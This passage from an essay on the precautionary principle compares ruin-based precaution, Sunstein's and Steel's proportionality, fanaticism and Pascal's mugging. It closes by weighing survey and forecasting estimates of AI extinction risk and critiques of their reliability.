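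When only one option risks ruin, the bounded version ignores ordinary countervailing risks, so they can't paralyze the decision. This makes the answer clear, but it can mean accepting great harm. Sunstein notes that many people think refusing genetically modified food could cause numerous deaths, since such food may be cheaper and more nutritious than existing food. If the crops carry a genuine risk of ruin, Taleb and colleagues would refuse them even if those people are right. A critic can therefore accept that the bounded version is consistent and still think its verdict is terrible.

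### When both options risk ruin

A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might release one that ends civilization, but it might also develop a vaccine that prevents a natural pandemic from ending it. Advanced AI may present a similar choice, if stopping its development also risks ruin. In such cases the bounded version forbids both options, so Sunstein's objection applies to it.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss doesn't help to choose between two options that could both cause ruin, because both have an infinite expected loss. If one had a 50% chance of ruin and the other had one chance in a million, anyone would choose the second, but comparing their expected losses would give no reason to prefer it.

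The argument from accumulation does better because it can compare total risks. Suppose that the laboratory brings a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin each year, and that closing it brings a one-in-50,000 chance of ruin each year from natural pandemics. Over a century, the risks are about 1% and 0.2%, so closing the laboratory would be safer. But if either estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could reverse. Estimates of such rare events can easily be that far off, yet in these cases the method of Taleb and colleagues depends on them.

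They might answer that such cases are rare. They hold that taking risks that could end in ruin is neither necessary nor normal, and they could cite the earth's long survival as evidence that refraining is usually safe. But that record is weak evidence that refusing a new technology is safe today, because most of it comes from before industry, and a country that refuses still lives with nuclear weapons, crowded cities and worldwide air travel.

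Critics can also exaggerate how often every option carries a risk of ruin. If a far-fetched story is enough to show that refusing a technology might lead to ruin, then every decision has possible ruin on both sides and the bounded version never gives an answer. Defenders need a minimum standard of evidence for threats from new technologies, and the same standard therefore has to apply to threats from refusing them.

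Taleb and colleagues also advise changing the options until none of them can lead to ruin. The laboratory might be able to develop its vaccines without handling any virus that could spread. Such an alternative is the best answer where it exists, but a regulator can't count on finding one. Sunstein made a similar point about energy in 2003, when solar power was far more expensive than it is now. He wrote that a country might avoid both coal and nuclear power by turning to solar power, but would then face problems of feasibility and expense.

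### Sunstein's principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein accepts some special caution about disasters. Even in 2003, he wrote that a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion danger makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed two narrower principles.

Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares at a fixed price. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why such flexibility has value.

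Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 30 units. There is a 20% chance that the valley contains a rare plant worth 100 units, and a year-long survey would show whether it does. Building now has an expected value of 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10. If the government waits, it will build only if the plant isn't there, which gives 0.8 × 30 = 24. Waiting has an expected value 14 units higher, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The government should wait if the delay loses 5 units, but build now if it loses 20.

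Ruin removes every later choice, so this reasoning favours strong precautions against it. It can also favour action over precaution, because some precautions have irreversible effects too. A country can't recover the money it spent replacing its power stations if the danger proves small, and deaths during a delay can't be undone.

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle recommends special precautions against worst cases. Sunstein gives three reasons for it:

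- people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is;
- politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later;
- regulators often can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

His 2003 article illustrates why people might accept some extra cost to avoid a large loss. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is only $19.80. They pay 20 cents extra for security, as they do when they buy insurance. Hardly anyone would pay $1,000 to avoid the same gamble.

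Sunstein differs from Taleb and colleagues mainly in setting this limit on what a precaution may cost. Both would act before the evidence is conclusive, and both treat irreversible, catastrophic harm differently from ordinary harm. But Sunstein compares the cost of a precaution with the danger it reduces, and he counts the dangers it creates. He can therefore recommend an option when both risk catastrophe, though the quality of his advice depends on his estimates.

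Sunstein and Taleb and colleagues also disagree about whether waiting will teach people enough. Accepting losses to keep an option open makes sense if useful information is likely to arrive, and Sunstein expects research to turn many uncertain risks into measurable ones. Taleb and colleagues hold that some systemic risks will remain unknown, because controlled experiments can't reproduce everything that happens in a complex system. A ban can end once researchers have learned enough if Sunstein is right, but it may have to be permanent if Taleb and colleagues are right, and its countervailing risks will then accumulate. Delaying a safe, high-yielding crop for two years loses the extra food from two years of harvests, whereas a permanent ban loses all the extra food the crop would ever have produced.

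## Can consistency and proportionality stop precaution from defeating itself?

Sunstein avoids paralysis by weighing a precaution's costs against the danger it reduces. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), tries to avoid paralysis while keeping precaution distinct from cost-benefit analysis.

He tries to answer what he calls the dilemma objection. On a weak reading, the precautionary principle means only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction against serious threats, which critics call true but trivial because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty. On a strong reading, they say, it refutes itself, because precautions carry risks too. In *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2016) gives the example of banning a drug because it may be dangerous, which can force people to use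 another that may be dangerous as well.

### Replies that Steel rejects

Some defenders add a de minimis threshold, a level of evidence below which regulators may ignore a risk. This removes far-fetched threats, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence of harm from the precaution also meets the threshold. If doctors have seen liver failure after both a drug and its substitute, the threshold does not let regulators ignore either risk.

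The philosopher Per Sandin applies the precautionary principle only to the danger that is salient at the time. When surgeons prescribe antibiotics as a precaution against infection, on his view the principle covers the infection but not the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel objects that anyone deciding how hospitals should prescribe antibiotics has good reason to consider resistance. Ignoring it would confirm the critics' complaint that precautionary thinkers fixate on one threat at a time.

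Another reply relies on the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a ban is a government action, so on this view the harm it causes should weigh more than the harm it prevents, which is the opposite of what the ban's defenders need.

Gardiner's restricted use of maximin avoids the contradiction, but Steel thinks it is arguably trivial. If a cheap precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, many decision rules that otherwise conflict will support taking it, though choices in environmental policy are seldom that easy.

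### The meta-principle, the tripod and proportionality

One of the three parts of Steel's account is the meta-precautionary principle, the weak reading, which he thinks has more content than critics allow. It rules out any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. It doesn't tell an agency whether to limit arsenic in drinking water to 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion, but it restricts how the agency may choose.

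That restriction conflicts with a common practice. Cost-benefit analysis, used alone, supports a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Without reliable probabilities, nobody can show this, so the precaution is delayed. The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions that in 1981 Ronald Reagan required cost-benefit analysis of all new federal regulations before their approval.

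The tripod is a template with three blanks: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. As in Carter and Peterson's analysis, the precaution applies when an activity meets both conditions. Steel calls each way of filling in the blanks a version of the principle. One version bans an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. Another replaces the activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to such harm. In ruin-based precaution, the harm condition is ruin, the knowledge condition is any genuine chance of it, and the precaution is to refrain from the activity.

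Proportionality is the requirement that a precaution match the severity and plausibility of the threat. Other defenders had invoked it before, pointing out that regulators can do much besides ban things. Steel thinks that isn't enough, because a mild measure can have serious side effects too. He therefore defines proportionality by two narrower rules:

- Consistency: regulators may not justify a precaution by a version of the principle that also recommends against it.
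- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, regulators should prefer the less costly.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have regulators build a version of the precautionary principle by choosing a safety target, counting any failure to meet it as the harm, and then adopting the least strict knowledge condition that still gives a consistent recommendation.

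### How the test works on a refrigerant

Suppose a company sells a new refrigerant gas. Chemists find in the laboratory that ultraviolet light breaks up the gas and that one fragment destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. They haven't measured any loss of ozone in the atmosphere. The regulator's safety target is to avoid a worldwide collapse of harvests, and the proposed precaution is a ban.

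The least strict knowledge condition is that the harm is conceivable. The harm from the gas meets this condition, so the rule requires a ban. But a ban could also conceivably cause harvests to collapse worldwide, if food rotted for lack of cooling, governments fell, and wars kept farmers from planting. The same rule therefore forbids the ban.

The regulator then tries "a scientifically plausible mechanism", the condition in a version that Steel favours. The gas still meets this condition because the laboratory reactions explain how it could destroy the ozone layer. The ban does not meet it, because older refrigerants can keep food cold at a somewhat higher price, so the ban wouldn't cause the loss of refrigeration that was supposed to lead to famine.

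| Knowledge condition | Does the gas meet it? | Does the ban meet it? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Yes | Yes | Ban, and don't ban |
| Plausible mechanism | Yes | No | Ban |
| Damage measured in the atmosphere or on farms | No | No | None |

The last condition produces no contradiction either, but it would make the regulator wait until the ozone was already disappearing, which the meta-principle rules out. Efficiency could still change the outcome. If sealing every cooling unit and recovering the gas from old ones would protect the ozone layer as well as a ban, at a third of the cost, the regulator should require that instead.

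The example matters for the bounded version of ruin-based precaution, which needs a minimum standard of evidence. Steel's method gives a basis for setting that standard, which must be high enough that the rule no longer forbids its own precautions. Taleb and colleagues treat any doubt that the chance of ruin is zero as decisive, so their knowledge condition is very close to "conceivable", which is too low by Steel's test.

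### Steel's climate example

The refrigerant ban passes the test because the evidence that it would cause a disaster is too weak. A precaution can also pass because its harm is too mild, as in Steel's treatment of climate change. Under his favoured version of the precautionary principle, governments should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. According to Manson's review, Steel calls the potential effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5% by 2050, and he sees little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe. The rule therefore supports the tax without also counting against it.

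The cost is modest compared with economic growth. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, a loss of 3.5% means it reaches the level otherwise expected for 2050 a little over a year late. This is an average, though, and a country that depends on coal exports could lose far more.

### Can regulators tune the thresholds?

Both results depend on the chosen thresholds, so a critic may suspect that regulators will choose them to get the answer they already want. The philosopher Christian Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, argues that there are countless ways to set the harm and knowledge conditions. Many of them recommend precautions that are proportional in Steel's sense but have radically different costs. Consistency and efficiency can test a precaution once regulators have chosen a version of these conditions, but they give little help in choosing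 one.

Steel's instruction to take the least strict workable knowledge condition narrows the choice a good deal. But regulators still have to choose the safety target, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose banning the refrigerant would leave poor countries without cheap cooling for vaccines, and records of earlier shortages suggest this would cause 20,000 deaths a year. A regulator whose target is to avoid a million deaths a year can ban the gas, because the ban would cause far fewer deaths than that.

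Another regulator sets the target at 10,000 deaths, which sounds more cautious. Now the gas and the ban could each cause the regulator to miss the target by a plausible mechanism. To avoid the contradiction of forbidding both, the regulator has to demand evidence from experience. Only the ban's harm has such evidence, in the shortage records. The rule therefore forbids the ban and leaves the gas on sale, so a lower tolerance for deaths has removed the protection against the greater danger.

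This is a serious weakness, although the consistency requirement does limit tuning. The same thresholds apply to the product and to the ban, so nobody can accept rumours about one and demand proof about the other. Steel doesn't claim to have removed judgment. He refuses to adopt any fixed standard of evidence, as Boyer-Kassem (2019) notes in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, which leaves a family of versions that nobody can apply without value judgments.

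When the harm is ruin, regulators have less room to adjust the target, because almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction. But one of Steel's main reasons for leaning towards precaution becomes weaker. That reason is that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems late and at great cost, and have rarely rushed into regulation that did serious harm. Boyer-Kassem points out that this record covers health and environmental policy, while Steel uses the principle more widely. No technology has ended humanity, so there is no comparable record of how often people were too slow to prevent ruin, or too quick to fear it.

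### What counts as a catastrophe?

Manson objects that harm conditions rely on undefined terms. He agrees that most people would call severe harm to many millions catastrophic, and that they wouldn't use the word for a 1 to 3.5% fall in output. But a regulator still needs to know how to classify the cases between these two easy ones, and how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

The same loss can look like a slow year for the economy or a catastrophe for health, depending on whether it is measured in money or lives. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year, so 1% is about $1 trillion and 3.5% about $3.5 trillion. Sunstein cited estimates of one death for every $7.25 million to $50 million of regulatory spending. If the same ratios held here, the tax would lead to between 20,000 and 480,000 deaths a year. This is not a forecast, because the ratios concern American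 regulations and governments could return the revenue from a carbon tax to poorer households.

Steel could answer that unchecked climate change would kill more people and reduce output more than the tax would. That answer is probably right, but it depends on comparing the sizes of the two harms, and his rule was supposed to test whether each harm passed a threshold.

Manson finds "irreversible" just as unclear. Steel seems to use it for damage that takes a long time to undo, but doesn't settle how long is too long. Human extinction avoids this problem because it is permanent, but a civilization might collapse and rebuild itself in a thousand years, and defenders of the bounded version have to decide whether that counts as ruin.

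Manson also fears that Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because he applies precaution to science as well as to policy. On Steel's account, scientists may consider the consequences of mistakes when they decide how much evidence is enough, provided that such values never override the pursuit of truth. With a genetically modified crop, for example, researchers working to precautionary standards would be more likely to report possible harm, their government would direct regulators to use a precautionary rule, and the regulators would pick a version of the rule designed for such crops.

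Safety margins can multiply in this way without anyone intending it. Toxicologists usually set the acceptable dose for people at a hundredth of the dose that proved acceptable in animals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If an agency adds another tenfold margin to be careful, the limit falls to a thousandth of the animal dose. It seems regulators could manage this by stating each margin openly, but Steel's definition of proportionality does not itself require them to.

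### When both sides meet the conditions

Suppose the older refrigerants are no longer available, so a ban could plausibly lead to the collapse of harvests too. The regulator can make the knowledge condition stricter until only one threat meets it, unless the evidence for both is equally good. In that case, any knowledge condition that excludes one threat also excludes the other, and the regulator cannot use the rule to decide.

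Steel holds that consistency rules out versions of the precautionary principle that ban everything. Munthe disagrees because he thinks such a version would at most be "practically inert", like a moral rule against torturing unicorns, which may be valid but has nothing to apply to. He adds a requirement that a plausible version must not systematically forbid every option. This gives regulators a reason to discard a version that always ends in deadlock, but it doesn't resolve a deadlock between two equally well supported threats.

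Ignorance makes such deadlocks more likely. Holm (2019), in *Deciding in the Dark*, discusses synthetic biology, the engineering of new organisms. Bedau and Triant had argued that decision-makers know too little about its consequences to rely on the precautionary principle. Holm thinks that Steel's tripod gives a strong answer to the charge of incoherence, but he worries that incoherence could return within Steel's framework. This could happen when evidence is scarce, because people who know little about the effects of either acting or refraining have few grounds for saying that one threat is better supported than the other.

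Defenders reply that the harms from regulating and not regulating are typically unequal, and the asbestos case supports them. There is less reason to be confident of this when the harm is ruin, since the virus laboratory could plausibly cause a pandemic or help to stop one. Consistency therefore settles only the cases where the evidence for one risk of ruin is much weaker than the evidence for the other.

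In some cases, the precautionary principle should give no recommendation. Steel applies the consistency test to pre-emptive war and concludes that if no version of the principle could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, the principle could not justify the invasion.

### Does precaution conflict with rational choice?

A rule can be free of contradiction and still conflict with other reasonable conditions on rational choice. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to prove that the precautionary principle conflicts with such conditions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of the proof but disputes three of its assumptions.

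Peterson assumes that decision-makers can list all the possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when they can't. Boyer-Kassem cites an example from two of them, Andy Stirling and David Gee, in which chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. The example also shows a limit of Steel's method. The refrigerant regulator could act because chemists had found a mechanism, but a danger that nobody has thought of can't meet any knowledge condition. Taleb and colleagues want restraint in those cases, and Steel's favoured version can't justify it.

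Peterson also assumes that people can trade fatal and non-fatal outcomes against each other. On this assumption, if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some cut in the probability of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the loss. Boyer-Kassem replies that anyone who accepts precaution already denies this, because they think no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe. He is right that the proof then has no force against them. But they must then refuse every such trade, even one that offers enormous benefits for a minute increase in risk.

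His remaining objection concerns Peterson's formula for precaution, which uses only the likeliest fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. He gives no probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. Method X kills the team in any of eight situations, each with a probability of about 5%. Method Y kills it in one situation with a probability of 15%. X is much more dangerous, at about 40% against 15%, but the formula favors X because it compares only 5% with 15%. If someone describes the eight situations as one, the formula favors Y, although nothing about the plant has changed.

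This objection is convincing, but it counts only against that formula. A better formula might face a similar proof. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule that considers all the fatal outcomes would be coherent, but he says he hasn't shown it. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem maintained his position in a further reply. Orri Stefánsson has since raised new problems, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, for readings of the principle, including Steel's, that conflict with standard cost-benefit analysis.

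### Proportionality in European policy

The European Commission had turned similar ideas into guidance for officials fifteen years before Steel's book. Its *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* of February 2000 calls for precautionary measures to be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already in place. The Commission also asks officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review measures as new scientific data arrive, and decide who must produce the missing evidence.

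The Commission uses "consistency" to mean treating like cases alike, whereas Steel uses it to mean that a rule doesn't forbid its own remedy. A ban on the refrigerant could pass Steel's test but fail the Commission's if officials still allowed an equally harmful gas in spray cans. A government can also fail Steel's test by treating every product with equal severity while ignoring the bans' own effects.

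The Commission also warns officials against aiming at zero risk, which is incompatible with the claim that ruin is infinitely bad. It also calls for review, which Steel's consistency and efficiency leave out. A regulator facing two equally plausible disasters could impose a temporary restriction, order research, and decide again when the evidence is less balanced. That works if researchers can study the danger safely and find the answer in time, which Taleb and colleagues doubt for some systemic risks.

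A Commission communication states policy and doesn't bind courts as a statute does, but in 2002 EU legislators made proportionality and review binding for precautionary measures on food. Although a statute can require officials to take proportionate measures, it can't specify in advance how much evidence of which harm will justify which restriction on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The philosopher Colin Klein, drawing on Steel's earlier work, argues that precaution is best understood as a norm about norms, so the laws based on it are likely to be coarser than people would hope.

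## Does refusing every chance of ruin lead to fanaticism?

Steel's method excludes far-fetched threats, because a rule that counts them forbids the precautions it requires. Treating ruin as an infinite loss brings those threats back, since even a minute chance of ruin then outweighs any certain good. Critics call this result fanaticism. Fanaticism can concern gains as well as losses. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes the part about losses as the claim that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is even worse.

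### How an infinite loss produces fanaticism

Suppose a vaccine is certain to save ten million lives but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.008, so a regulator who compares the two figures will approve the vaccine. If she counts extinction as an infinite loss, she has to refuse it, however many lives it would save.

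Now suppose that refusing the vaccine carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, because the disease might mutate. Refusing is then a million times as dangerous as the vaccine, but the regulator has no reason to prefer the vaccine because, as with the virus laboratory, the losses on both sides are infinite. She rejects any risk of extinction as long as she believes that another option is perfectly safe, but is indifferent between the options once she admits that they all carry some risk.

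### Ranking options by their chance of ruin

One repair is to choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and consider other benefits only to break ties. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) examine this idea for infinite gains, such as eternal life. They reject the view that all gambles on an infinite prize are equally good, because a ticket that wins whenever another does, and sometimes when the other doesn't, must be better.

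Their argument for ranking by probability also works for ruin. Suppose option A ends in ruin in one case in a million, and option B ends in ruin in that case and one other. The two options are equally bad in the shared case. In the remaining cases taken together, A is safe and B still carries some chance of ruin, so anyone who thinks no finite good can make up for such a chance prefers A. So A is better overall, whatever else B offers.

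This removes the indifference. The regulator now approves the vaccine, because one in a trillion is less than one in a million. But it makes the fanaticism worse. Suppose she has to choose between two vaccines, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and the other with that chance plus one in a trillion. She has to reject the riskier vaccine even if it would save ten million more people, because of a difference in risk that nobody could measure.

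Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the practical effect with a future civilization that is almost sure an infinite payoff is impossible. It can spend its resources on building an excellent society or on research into infinite payoffs. Its leaders would choose the research and continue it even as the results became less promising, because they would never be certain that an infinite payoff was impossible. Likewise, a government that put the chance of ruin first would neglect its hospitals for as long as another asteroid telescope lowered that chance more than spending on hospitals would.

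The two aims may coincide in practice. A healthy and educated population is probably better at avoiding extinction, so the government might still fund the hospitals. Beckstead and Thomas accept that infinite and finite considerations could overlap like this, but they point out that the reasons would still be strange, because the suffering lung cancer causes would be a minor reason to prevent it.

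Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical because it works like a dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. Stefánsson argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that any attempt to model precaution this way faces a trilemma, with choice cycles and paralysis as two of the possible results.

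The regulator's preferences can form a cycle if she ignores differences in the chance of ruin that are smaller than one in a million. Suppose pesticides A, B and C carry chances of ruin of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million, and each gives a better harvest than the one before. She prefers B to A and C to B for the extra food, since each step adds only 0.6 in a million. But she prefers A to C, because the difference between them, 1.2 in a million, is too large for her to ignore. If she ignores no differences, she has to know which option has the higher chance of ruin, however close the two are, and she will hardly ever know that.

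### Manson's comparison with Pascal's wager

In 2002, Manson compared extreme precaution with Pascal's wager. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe his target as what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions against any catastrophe that, for all anyone knows, is possible. Pascal can be read as recommending Christian belief as such a precaution, on the grounds that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe.

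The best-known reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection. For all anyone knows, God rewards people who fit their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to avoid punishment. Belief could then lead to the punishment it was meant to avoid. Manson argues that a precaution might also lead to catastrophe, for all anyone knows. A campaigner might want to ban a new sunscreen because it could kill the ocean's plankton and starve humanity. The manufacturer can answer that, without the sunscreen, skin cancer might kill the one scientist who would have stopped the next pandemic. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid a choice, both selling the sunscreen and banning it are forbidden.

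A defender who ranks options by their chance of ruin can correctly reply that the two catastrophes need not be equally likely, but nobody has grounds for estimating either chance. If someone guesses two in a trillion for the plankton and one in a trillion for the scientist, the sunscreen is banned whatever its benefits, and swapping the guesses reverses the decision.

Franklin complains in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that philosophers enjoy inventing gods with strange motives, while people who make real decisions, such as safety engineers at nuclear power plants, cannot indulge in this. This is a fair defence of practical caution, since engineers ignore invented hazards and concentrate on those they have some reason to expect. But a regulator who does the same no longer treats every chance of ruin as decisive.

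### Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism can arise even when the stakes are finite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the offer until it is large enough to make up for Pascal's doubts.

Suppose the wallet is worth ten happy days to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises 100 quadrillion happy days, the offer is worth 100 days on average, and Pascal should hand over the wallet. The mugger has given him no evidence and can always name a larger number. Bostrom's story is about a reward, but a threat would work as well. If Pascal regarded ruin as an infinite loss, the mugger wouldn't need to name a number.

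### The devil's fifty thousand offers

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty in the mugging arises for many ways of handling risk, not just expected value. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. That seems a good trade, so the man accepts. The devil then offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the chance that the ticket works, and so on.

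| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the man is almost certain to die that night. He can avoid this result in only two ways. He can refuse some trade along the way, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. He then holds that, at that point, no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or he can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He could then approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. If he rejects both options,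 he has to accept fanaticism, which they call recklessness.

The same choice arises for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 10,000 lives seems worse than a certain loss of 1,000, and a slightly smaller chance of losing 100,000 seems worse still. After about 27,600 such steps, a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unimaginable loss is worse than the certain loss of 1,000 lives.

But human extinction may not be a large enough loss for this argument. Seven tenfold steps from 1,000 lives are enough to include everyone alive, and the probability is still 99.3%. If humanity's future would contain 10¹⁶ people, more than a million times the present population, only six more steps are needed to include them all, which lowers the probability to 98.7%. The one-in-a-trillion risk from the vaccine would then mean an average loss of 10,000 lives, still far fewer than the ten million it saves. A defender of precaution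 can therefore give extinction an enormous but finite value and still approve the vaccine. Refusing it would require treating the loss as infinite or assuming a far larger future.

### Wilkinson's defence and the case for bounded value

Some philosophers accept fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 to give away, who can either prevent a death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics, which has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson concludes that the donor should fund the physics, however small the chance.

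He admits that this seems absurd, but he doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict a defendant when the fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions about what to do when the chance is one in a trillion are unreliable.

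Wilkinson's main argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose a donor who rejects fanaticism does not think a certain risky option is better than a safe one. She cares about the total value of the world, including the past, and she is uncertain how good or bad life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that if her uncertainty is spread widely enough, the risky option has at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total, and a higher chance of reaching some, so she has to prefer it. But she knows that if archaeologists learned what life there was like, she would stop preferring it, whatever the answer was. He thinks this is more irrational than fanaticism.

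The usual alternative is to put an upper limit on value, so that each extra happy year adds less than the one before. The devil's tenfold increases then eventually add almost nothing, and the man can reasonably refuse. The limit also avoids a paradox that Beckstead and Thomas derive from fanaticism. Given any sure thing, a fanatic will prefer a half chance of some large enough prize. He will prefer a quarter chance of some still larger prize to getting the first one for certain, and so on. He must then rank a gamble that combines all these chances above every prize it can pay out, so he would trade whatever he won for another try.

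Bounded value has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. A second toss offers 10⁸⁰ happy years, but its misery lasts one second longer. If ten billion years is already close to the limit, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years. Bounded value also makes the good someone can do now depend on how much good already exists in distant galaxies. And it is harder to accept a limit on how bad suffering can be, since each additional year of a bad life seems as bad as the last. But extinction is mainly a loss of future good lives, so an upper limit on their value would still limit how bad extinction could be.

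None of these positions justifies refusing every chance of ruin. If value is bounded, extinction is a finite loss, and a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough chance of it. If Wilkinson is right, tiny probabilities matter for gains as well as losses, so his donor might have to accept a small risk of ruin for a chance of an even larger good. Taleb and colleagues get a rule against every such risk only by treating ruin, but no gain, as infinite. Yet if harm that lasts forever is infinite, so is the gain from a technology that lets civilization last forever.

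### Are the chances of AI catastrophe tiny?

People who want precaution about advanced AI answer that the charge of fanaticism doesn't apply to them, because they estimate the chance of ruin in percentages rather than trillionths. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives this answer to the comparison with Pascal's wager in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024).

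Surveys support him. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question mentioned human inability to control AI systems, the median rose to 10%.

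In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, discussed existential risks for months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38% (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023).

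Even the lowest of these figures is high enough to take seriously without treating ruin as an infinite loss. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people is an average loss of about 30 million lives, and a 5% chance is an average loss of 400 million. The case for a proposed restriction also depends on how much it lowers the chance and what people would lose because of it. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save eight million lives on average, which might or might not outweigh the loss from going without the technology.

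The argument for precaution about AI can avoid fanaticism if it treats estimates of the risk of ruin, such as 5%, as ordinary probabilities. But the charge of fanaticism still applies to someone who would stop AI at 5% because ruin is infinitely bad, since the same reasoning would lead them to stop it at one in a trillion.

### Can anyone estimate such chances?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) criticize the probability estimates themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither basis exists for human extinction by AI, which leaves only subjective judgment, and that expressing this judgment as a number makes it look more precise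 than it is.

Forecasters' track records don't settle the matter, because exaggerating the chance of a rare event barely worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if 1% were right, so you couldn't tell from her record that her estimates were ten thousand times too high. There are also signs that the estimates are unreliable. A change of wording doubled the median answer in the survey of researchers, and the specialists' estimates in the tournament were still about eight times as high as the superforecasters' after months of discussion.

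One reply is that the numbers are at least clearer than words. The writer Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), arguing that "5%" expresses a degree of belief more usefully than "unlikely", and that some forecasters who use such numbers have good records. He is right that people can't avoid judging how likely things are. But skill at forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

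A stronger reply is that an unreliable estimate isn't necessarily too high. The median researcher's 5% would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 billion for the true chance to be one in a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to distrust the figure, but these don't show that the chance is tiny. Taleb and colleagues say that precaution applies whether the probabilities are known or uncertain. That goes too far, because people are just as uncertain about the sunscreen and the plankton. The argument for taking AI more seriously than the sunscreen has to come from evidence about how AI could cause a catastrophe, which a survey can't supply.

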